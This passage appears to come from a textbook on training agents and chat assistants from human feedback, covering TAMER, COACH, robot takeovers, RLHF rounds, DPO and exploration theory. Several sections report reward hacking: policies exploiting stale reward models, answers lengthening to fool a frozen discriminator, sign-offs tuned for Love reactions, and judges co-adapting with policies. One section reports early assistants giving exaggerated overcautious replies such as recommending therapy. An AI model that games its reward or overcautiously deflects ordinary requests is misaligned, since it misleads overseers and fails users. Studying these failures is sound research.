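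The agent can explore without taking random actions. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the action's predicted score eventually falls below that of another, and the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions.

The trainer's reaction time matters when the agent acts quickly. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. In Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second, a key press clearly refers to the latest move. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain momentum. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has already taken another action by the time the trainer presses a key.

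TAMER therefore divides each press among the recent steps, according to how likely each one is to be the step the trainer meant. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely. If a step has just ended when the press arrives, the division is as follows:

| Time of the step, in seconds before the press | Share of the press |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0% |
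| 0.15 to 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 37.5% |

The second step gets only 25% because just 0.1 of its 0.15 seconds falls within the assumed range.

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents, and told them that practice would take about 10 minutes and the real experiment about 15. By their third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average, compared with 5 for the best of the other learning programs in the comparison. But the strongest of those programs eventually reached 586,103 lines, after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

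In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network that could learn from screen images. To save human time, they first trained the image-processing part of the network on random play. They also stored every key press and reused it many times. They allowed for feedback delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, so one press could apply to about 76 steps of the game.

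Standard reinforcement learning does poorly on Atari Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because points are rare. To test Deep TAMER on the game, nine trainers each practised for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, with about 1,000 key presses. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

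### Praise depends on how good the agent already is

TAMER's model works best if the trainer always gives the same feedback on the same action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people don't always give such consistent feedback. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

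The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. On the first two walks, depending on the group, it was bad (it crossed the forbidden squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest allowed route). On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that walk, which was identical in all three groups.

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
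|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues compare this to the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions it would normally take there, and an action's advantage is Q − V. Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst one, V is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of about +5 and the best action about +10. Once the agent nearly always picks the best one, V is about 10, so the middle action's advantage falls to about −5 and the best action's to about 0. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will therefore praise the best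 action less as the agent learns to choose it.

People who judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour have in effect already subtracted the baseline that a policy gradient uses. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses their feedback f directly as the weight:

change in parameters ∝ f × ∇ log π(a)

Any praise makes an action more likely, however faint it is, and silence changes nothing.

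In TAMER, a small reward can instead act as a correction. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. If the model had predicted, say, a reward of 10 for staying and 5 for driving, a single reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down until it fell below the one for driving. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards and chose a model that can adapt to such changes, but here that adaptation causes the robot to unlearn the correct response.

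With COACH, a trainer taught the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The robot made a decision every 0.033 seconds, so COACH applied each reward to what the robot had been doing six decisions earlier. It also gave earlier decisions a share of the reward. For ordinary rewards, this share halved for about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special reward of +4, it halved only about every four minutes, so the trainer could reinforce a whole sequence at once. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

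MacGlashan and colleagues also argued that COACH converges to a locally optimal policy if people's feedback equals the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally even with such feedback, and proposed a variant that they proved converges.

### Taking over the controls

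Disapproval guides an agent efficiently when it has few actions to choose from. The Bowling agent had four actions and the TurtleBot five. Each action for an industrial arm sets how fast it moves and turns along six dimensions, and two arms together have twelve. If a trainer disapproves of one movement, countless others remain and most of them are also wrong, so it is quicker to show the robot a right one.

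Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL around such corrections. Training has four parts:

1. *Success classifier.* An operator steers the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. It then gives the robot a reward for completing the task and nothing otherwise.
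2. *Demonstrations.* The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times.
3. *Takeovers.* The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the operator steers it with a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick, and then lets go.
4. *Off-policy learning.* Meanwhile, the learning algorithm draws half of its training data from the demonstrations and takeovers and half from everything that happened during practice. On-policy training couldn't use the operator's actions.

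The researchers compared HIL-SERL with a policy that imitates people instead of learning from rewards. For most tasks, this policy had the same number of practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. In the last two rows, it learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
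|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

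HIL-SERL is faster partly because it discounts later rewards. The memory card task used a discount factor of 0.97 per step, so a success that comes 35 steps earlier is worth almost three times as much. Imitation does not reward finishing faster than the operator.

A perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The robot's starting position also varied by only a few centimetres for most tasks, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

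### Why a takeover helps with exploration

To find out how much the takeovers contributed, Luo and colleagues left them out on three tasks and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead of 20 to compensate.

| | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, no takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

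Without human help, the robot faced the same problem as in the combination lock example and practically never completed a task. Demonstrations added plenty of successes to the data, but this didn't help at all on the dashboard panel. This is probably because experts rarely make beginners' mistakes, so their demonstrations don't show what to do once both arms are pushing a panel against the edge of its slots. The robot may spend most of its early attempts in situations like that.

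When an operator takes over, they start from the robot's own mistake. Suppose the robot reliably makes the first six of the lock's ten choices correctly but always gets the seventh wrong. It scores 0 every time, the same as if it had got the first choice wrong. An operator who steps in at the seventh choice takes the robot into a part of the task it has never seen. If the operator then lets go, the robot can explore the eighth choice by itself.

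A takeover thus does for a physical robot roughly what loading saved states did for Salimans and Chen's agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

The learning algorithm then passes the value of a success back to the actions that led to it. It estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus 0.97 times the value of what follows, so a success 10 steps away is worth 0.74 and one 50 steps away is worth 0.22. Once a takeover has connected a bad position to a success, these estimates favor leaving that position, and the robot can look for a better way out than the operator's.

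Luo and colleagues warn, though, against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. The algorithm then overestimates how good the robot's position was, which can make training unstable. They saw faster progress when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

The robot reached 100% on flipping with demonstrations alone, so it didn't need takeovers. It is hard to intervene in a flip once it is under way. For the same reason, the researchers used only demonstrations for the Jenga task.

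### Corrections for large robot models

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for every task. Recent work starts with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model already succeeds some of the time, so rewards are less rare from the start.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a robot at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If its prediction falls from 300 steps to 200 after only 50 steps, the robot has made 50 steps more progress than expected, and those actions count as good.

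The model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Every human correction automatically gets the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct well. When the robot performs the task, the label is always set to "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. The robot's output per hour first fell, then rose to twice its original level. By the end, the robot folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled the output and roughly halved the failures.

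Some tasks needed no corrections. In a test with a single T-shirt, the initial policy often failed to leave the collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 attempts without any takeovers raised the success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help with exploration. They don't expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed, which the robot can learn from its own attempts.

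*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, makes training faster by leaving the large model unchanged. A small network adjusts the movements the large model proposes, and training penalises it for straying too far from them. People mark successes and can take over from the robot. After at most a few hours of practice, success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%, and robots completed the hardest parts of the tasks up to three times as fast.

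### Tired, inconsistent and tied to one robot

Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible reason, but their dog experiment supports another, since people's ratings changed after only two short walks. The Tetris trainers stopped because they saw no more room for improvement, so a drop in feedback is weak evidence that trainers are tired. Fatigue could still matter more with HIL-SERL, where an operator may have to pay attention for hours rather than 15 minutes. In the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, takeovers became shorter and rarer until the robot needed none, but the operator still had to watch it.

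Corrections also vary in quality. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's attempt and that even experts don't do it consistently well. The problem is worse with humanoid robots, whose whole body and fingers are hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026) found that operators' corrections to these robots are often hesitant, inefficient or even wrong. It therefore trains a network to estimate how much each piece of experience helps, instead of treating every correction as expert behaviour.

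*BEE* (2026) uses the fact that people's corrections are consistent along some dimensions of movement but not others. An operator guiding a plug into a socket might always line it up the same way but approach at a different speed each time. The method predicts how consistent corrections would be along each dimension, then keeps the policy close to the human where consistency is high and gives it more freedom where it is low. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for Xu and colleagues' method, and needed the fewest interventions on all three real-world tasks.

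The need for one operator per robot is harder to remove. An operator has to take over at the right moment, so one person can't easily supervise several robots, whereas marking an attempt as a success or failure can wait until it is over. In one laundry experiment, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts per round on four robots without corrections, and output per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. Training without corrections worked here because the robots could already fold most of the clothes.

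*UniIntervene* (2026) tries to automate the takeovers. It predicts whether the robot's current actions will make progress on the task. If they won't, a separate recovery policy steers the robot back to a useful position, and the recovery becomes training data, as an operator's correction would.

Even when takeovers are automatic, a person still has to reset the task. In the Jenga task, the robot made about 500 attempts of two seconds each, or about 17 minutes of movement. Training took 75 minutes because a person had to judge every attempt and set up the tower again.

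## Chat assistants trained in rounds of human ratings

Hundreds of people can rate a chat assistant at once, and they don't have to reset anything or keep pace with a moving robot. But the version they rate usually stays fixed while they work. The assistant learns nothing from their ratings until the developer has collected them, updated the reward model and trained a new version.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained in rounds of human ratings and updated about once a week in the last stage of the project. Meta collected ratings every week for the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023), but trained new versions less often.

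### Why a language model does not stall at the start

If a language model chose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, its chance of producing any particular 50-token answer would be about 1 in 10^225. Many answers are acceptable, but far too few to make a random one likely. Raters comparing pairs of answers would see only gibberish and call nearly every pair a tie.

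*Pretraining* solves this problem before anyone rates an answer. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which makes sensible sentences likely. It still tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, so developers also train it on example answers. Meta had people write 27,540 prompts with answers and trained the model to imitate the answers. When the team checked 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as those written by people. The team concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers than writing them.

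Anthropic's assistant needed even less help. Bai and colleagues skipped the stage of imitating newly written answers and started with a pretrained model that they had taught to behave as if its prompt contained a few example conversations.

The model only has to answer well some of the time. If 5% of its answers to a prompt are good, a sample of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one good answer. If only one answer in a million is good, the chance falls to 0.0016%. Meta's team found that the highest reward in a sample kept rising as they drew up to 100 answers per prompt, while the median stayed flat. The gap between the two is roughly what the model can gain by learning from its best answers.

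The training data can still lack some kinds of good answers. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke the assistant and pick the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. Beyond the first exchange, the data showed what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed this.

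### One round of ratings

A round has six steps:

1. *Sample answers.* A rater writes a message, and the assistant produces two answers, which may come from different versions of the model.
2. *Collect judgements.* The rater picks the better answer. At Anthropic the conversation then continued, and it typically produced about four comparisons. Meta also asked how much better the chosen answer was.
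3. *Check quality.* Anthropic spot-checked how well its raters wrote and how varied their conversations were. It did not select them by how often they agreed with its researchers, and a later check found only about 63% agreement. It also dropped comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference.
4. *Refit the reward model.* Both developers combined the new comparisons with earlier ones.
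5. *Retrain the policy.* Anthropic trained a new policy each round with a policy-gradient algorithm. Meta at first sampled several answers per prompt and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. It later added a policy-gradient stage.
6. *Deploy the new version.* Raters talk to it, and the next round begins. Both developers used more than one version at a time, partly to compare them and partly to keep the answers varied, since reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike.

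Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The last column of the table shows how often the final reward model correctly predicted the raters' choices in each stage.

| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

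The last stage took about five weekly rounds, with roughly 4,400 comparisons in each. To test whether comparisons of newer answers were more useful for training than comparisons of old ones, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons of the initial model's answers, and the other from an even mixture of all three stages. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant, so the improvement did not come from having more data. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the weekly updates, because the mixture also included comparisons from the second stage.

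Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions. Meta's own reward models scored the assistant above ChatGPT more than half the time after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the largest model in 36% of comparisons and rated 31.5% as ties.

The third version, which had learned only from the second version's answers, was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones. The team fixed the problem in later rounds by adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data.

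### Fifty-two corrections a year

Weekly rounds of ratings allow about 52 corrections to the model a year, however many people take part. Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 because the company hired more annotators and they became faster. If each comparison took three minutes, the last batch would have kept about 310 people busy for a 40-hour week. With twice as many people, Meta could have collected about half a million comparisons that week, but they would all have concerned the same few versions of the model.

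A developer can instead use extra raters to finish each round sooner, but this shortens only the rating. Suppose a round consists of five days of rating and two days of training and checks. Twice as many raters would shorten the round to four and a half days, and no number of raters could shorten it to less than two. Two days is realistic for training and checks, since policy-gradient training of the largest Llama 2 model took 18 to 37 hours (200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each).

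### What goes wrong between rounds

The reward model doesn't change between rounds, while the policy shifts towards answers that can be quite different from any that people have compared. The predicted reward may then keep rising while the real quality falls, as with the frozen reward models in the Atari games.

Bai and colleagues found signs of this when they asked raters to compare versions saved during training. The assistant improved, but not in line with the reward model's predictions. Because such comparisons are slow and expensive, they also tried a test that needs no new ratings. They split their existing comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used the scores from one of them to train a policy. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This test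 can miss errors that both reward models share.

In the first of four simulated rounds, Wolf and colleagues found that once the policy had moved far enough from the starting model, its true reward fell below zero. By the fourth round, the reward model had learned from newer answers, and the true reward stayed positive even at that distance. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round worked most reliably. Policies that continued from a badly degraded predecessor did not recover, even with an updated reward model.

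*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives a simple example of such a failure. The reward comes from a network that learns to distinguish written demonstrations from the model's answers. When the researchers froze this network, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because length had initially helped the network tell the two apart. Updating the network during training suppressed this growth.

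Comparisons also become less informative as the assistant improves. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that better answers are closer in quality, so a reward model trained on earlier answers is worse at telling them apart. Over Meta's 14 batches, annotators increasingly chose "negligibly better" or "unsure". On such pairs, the reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 80.7% for pairs with a "significantly better" answer. A random agent also produces near-ties, but because all its attempts are bad.

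### Updating more often, or in larger batches

Updating the reward model more often helps keep it current. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for training a language model with 9 billion parameters at Google DeepMind. One schedule trained a new reward model and a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons, or about eight rounds for 200,000 comparisons. Shorter rounds improve the results but require more computation. If every round trains on all the data so far, eight rounds process 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 batches of data, while sixteen rounds of half the size process the equivalent of 68 of those batches.

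Another schedule avoids starting over by making a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues used a program to simulate the raters, so the ratings arrived immediately. Human raters would have to be available throughout training to rate new answers.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked how *rarely* an agent can update without learning much more slowly. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a robot, these might include speed and energy use. Each pair of attempts has a vector x, which lists how the two differ in each feature. The agent keeps track of the matrix

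V = λI + sum of x xᵀ over all pairs

where λ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. The determinant of V measures how much the pairs can reveal about the weights. It grows most when a new pair differs in ways that earlier pairs did not.

In a *lazy update*, the agent collects pairs until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update, where C is a number the designer chooses. It then asks for judgements and refits the reward model. Like Kong and Yang's rule for choosing questions, the determinant doesn't depend on anyone's answers, which lets many people judge a batch at the same time.

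The agent also keeps exploring while it waits. It adds random noise to its estimate of the weights, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and trains a policy on each noisy version. It then pairs an attempt by each of these policies with one by a policy trained on the original estimate.

In the simplest case, there is one feature, the two attempts always differ by 1, and λ is 1. The determinant then grows by 1 with every pair. With C = 1, the agent updates each time the determinant doubles, so each batch is about twice as large as the last. It needs about 10 updates for 1,000 pairs and 20 for a million. In general, the number of updates for T pairs is at most

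d / log(1 + C) × log(1 + T × B² / (λd))

where B limits how large an attempt's features can be. The guaranteed limit on regret, or lost value, grows only by a factor of √(1 + C), or 41% for C = 1.

The limit on updates depends much more on the number of features than on the number of pairs. With 100 features, a million pairs, and B and λ about 1, the formula allows about 1,330 updates, which would take more than 25 years of weekly rounds. Setting C to 99 reduces this to 200 updates, or just under four years, but makes the limit on regret ten times as large as without lazy updates. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may need fewer updates in practice. Still, a chat assistant's reward model uses far more than 100 features, so the theorem does not show that 52 rounds a year are enough.

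Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated preferences. It performed about as well as training on the true reward. But the method trains a new policy for every round of attempts, which would take a great deal of computation with a large language model.

### Reactions from users

A deployed assistant also gets feedback from its users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of its messages receive one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a reaction. At the usual rate, collecting that many reactions takes about 100 million messages, so feedback this rare is useful only to a developer with a very large number of users.

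Han and colleagues combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' comparisons. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0.1 or 0.3 for Love reactions. In a live test, the lower weight increased Love reactions by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. Both versions scored somewhat worse on helpfulness and safety, and the higher weight hurt helpfulness more. Optimizing too strongly for Love reactions also taught the assistant to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

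Such a test takes a lot of traffic. Each version answered at least a million prompts, but a million prompts yield only about 1,000 Love reactions at the usual rate. With that many, an increase of 9.7% would be about two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish from chance. Han and colleagues checked the reward model against past live tests of ten versions of the assistant, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions. The company can therefore save time by using the reward model to reject an unpromising version before any user sees it.

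### AI judges

The most direct way to speed up a round is to have an AI model compare the answers. In the earlier example, this would cut the round from seven days to little more than two. The best-known method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles. The assistant criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and learns to give the revised answers. An AI model then judges pairs of answers by the same principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this reduces the need for human labels on harmlessness.

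The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. An AI judge can also assess the policy's latest answers during training. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a study in which such immediate feedback worked better than both AI feedback collected in advance and traditional human feedback.

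The main drawback is that the reward model now learns the AI judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. More AI labels do not correct this. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but the AI judge prefers it 40% of the time. A reward model trained on a million of this judge's labels would reliably favour the longer answer. A sample of 400 human comparisons would be enough to reveal the mismatch, because its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to use both kinds of label, and the statistical review cites work from 2026 on combining many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

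Another risk arises when the model that judges answers is also updated during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a method that improves this reward model at every training step, using the policy's latest answers instead of new human labels. This helps the reward model keep up as the policy changes. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if the judge and the policy adapt to each other without outside evidence, both can settle on the same shortcuts.

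AI feedback also doesn't settle whose preferences the assistant should follow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises this problem for human raters and notes that some criticisms of human feedback also apply to Constitutional AI, where somebody has to choose the principles.

It is hard to tell how much laboratories relied on each kind of feedback in 2025 and 2026. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most providers still depended heavily on human feedback and one major provider used Constitutional AI, but providers disclosed little about the process. Han and colleagues' experiment shows one mixture that Meta used in 2025: annotators' comparisons for helpfulness, their comparisons for safety, and users' reactions. For Llama 2, Meta had disclosed how it combined its own comparisons with public datasets, some of which other laboratories had released. *Decoding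 Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found no such information in the follow-up work.

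## Choosing which answers people compare: theory and the Gemma experiments

When people rate a chat assistant, they usually compare two answers sampled at random from the model. If good answers are rare, the raters may never see one, however often the developer updates the model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that the number of comparisons needed can then grow exponentially as developers relax the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Researchers have since looked for better ways to choose the answers. In one experiment at Google DeepMind, using fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same result as using 200,000, although all the labels came from a program rather than from people.

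### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers rarely train a language model for reward alone. They also penalise it for moving away from the starting model, partly because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those people have judged. Training then maximises the average of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is its probability under the current model and π_ref(y) its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times likelier than at the start costs 0.46 points. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best value for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was around 0.01 to 0.02.

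The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

where the constant is the same for all answers to a prompt. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this equation to do without a separate reward model. It puts β × log(π/π_ref) in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself until it predicts people's choices. If a person prefers answer A to answer B, the loss is

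loss = −log σ(β × log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β × log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled A's probability and halved B's. The model then predicts that people prefer A 53% of the time. To predict 88%, it would have to make A about 485 million times likelier relative to B than it was at the start. With a small β, a clear preference can therefore move the model a very long way, provided that A comes up at all.

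### When the best answer never comes up

In each round of online DPO, the current model writes two answers, a person picks one, and the model trains on all the comparisons so far.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a usual one and a better one worth 2 points more. People who saw both would prefer the better one 88% of the time, but the starting model writes it with probability e^(−1/β). At β = 0.1, this probability is 1 in 22,026, so with two answers per pair, the better answer first appears after about 11,000 pairs on average. At β = 0.05, it takes about 240 million pairs, or 12 million hours at three minutes per comparison.

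The penalty makes it natural to let the starting probability depend on β. Switching entirely to the better answer incurs a penalty of β × log(e^(1/β)), which is 1 point for any β. The reward rises by 2 points, so the net gain is 1 point. If the better answer added less than 1 point of reward, the penalty would outweigh the gain and the best policy would hardly ever use that answer. With a smaller β, rarer answers become worth switching to, but random sampling takes longer to find them.

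Until the better answer appears, both answers in every pair are the usual one. The two terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy, and the starting model fits these comparisons as well as any other. In the same way, a constant reward model fits a set of ties.

Xie and colleagues used a gap of half a point and a starting probability of e^(−1/(8β)). They proved that for up to

½ × exp(1/(8β))

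rounds, online DPO can stay at least an eighth of a point below the best achievable value, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does (about 37%). The formula gives about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, but only about 260 at β = 0.02.

This is a worst case, because the proof assumes that when several policies fit the data equally well, training keeps the starting model. It also assumes that what the model learns about one answer doesn't affect another. In a real language model, answers share words and ideas, so training on common answers also changes the probability of rare ones, which can help or hurt.

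### Optimism about untried answers

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, differs from online DPO in two ways. The current model writes only one answer in each pair, and the starting model writes the other. Training also minimises an extra term along with the DPO loss:

α × (sum of log π(y′) over the starting model's answers y′ so far)

where α is a small positive number. Minimising this term makes the starting model's typical answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has hardly tried.

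This is a form of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, a standard principle in the theory of exploration. An agent acts as if the most favourable view that fits its data were true, so it either earns a high reward or soon gets evidence against that view.

The connection with optimism comes from the constant in the reward equation. For the best policy, this constant equals V, the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach. If a familiar answer's reward is known, a lower π(y) for that answer implies a higher V, so a model that avoids its usual answer acts as if a better one existed. In the example with β = 0.1, cutting the usual answer's probability to 1 in 22,000 implies that V is 1 point above that answer's reward, which is correct in this case. If the untried answer were worse, it would lose its comparisons, and the DPO loss would raise the usual answer's probability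 again.

With XPO, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best value grows roughly like

C × log N / ε²

for rewards in a fixed range. N is the number of policies under consideration. C, the *coverability*, measures how well a single mixture of answers could cover everything that any of these policies might write. In the two-answer example, an even mixture covers both answers and C is at most 2. Earlier guarantees depended on how well the *starting model* covers the answers, and the corresponding number there is about 22,000.

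Coverability can also be very large. For the combination lock with ten choices, if each combination has its own policy, C is 4^10 and optimism doesn't help. XPO helps when a rare answer is one of a manageable number of possibilities, or when the policies are similar enough for one mixture to cover them. XPO's extra term also makes the optimisation harder, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get worse as β shrinks.

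### Opponents that lose every time

Xie and colleagues' error bound also contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, so the number of comparisons in their guarantee grows like e^(4R). They considered such exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry formula because every earlier guarantee had it too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that it can be avoided.

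The problem comes from comparing good answers with much worse ones. Suppose two good answers score 8 and 10, and a bad one scores 0. The answer scoring 8 beats the bad one 99.97% of the time, and the answer scoring 10 beats it 99.995% of the time. A person would have to make thousands of these comparisons to get even a hint of which good answer is better. If the person compares the two good answers directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a dozen comparisons are usually enough to identify it.

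Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the opponent. In each stage of training, a fixed opponent writes one answer in every pair. The learning model gets a bonus for its estimated chance of beating that opponent rather than for its estimated reward. The model trained in one stage becomes the opponent in the next.

When the opponent is much too weak, a stage can't identify the best answer, but it can find answers better than the opponent's by a fixed amount. After about R stages, the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy, and comparisons can then be used to detect the differences that matter. Chen and colleagues proved that if an answer is at most 1 point ahead of the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in winning probability.

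The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows like

d × R^7 / ε²

where d is the number of features that people's preferences depend on. If R doubles from 5 to 10, this grows 128-fold, while e^(4R) grows about 485 million-fold. Both formulas are upper limits, so actual training may need far fewer comparisons. The guarantee for SE-POPO also requires β to shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

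### Optimism that leads nowhere

Li and Yan showed that optimism can even make a common answer rare. In their example, the starting model writes each of three possible answers, A, B and C, a third of the time. A is worth 1 point, and the others are worth nothing. They analysed an earlier method called VPO, in which the current model writes both answers in each comparison and gets a bonus for answers that might be much better than a fixed reference mixture. In the example, this mixture is mostly A.

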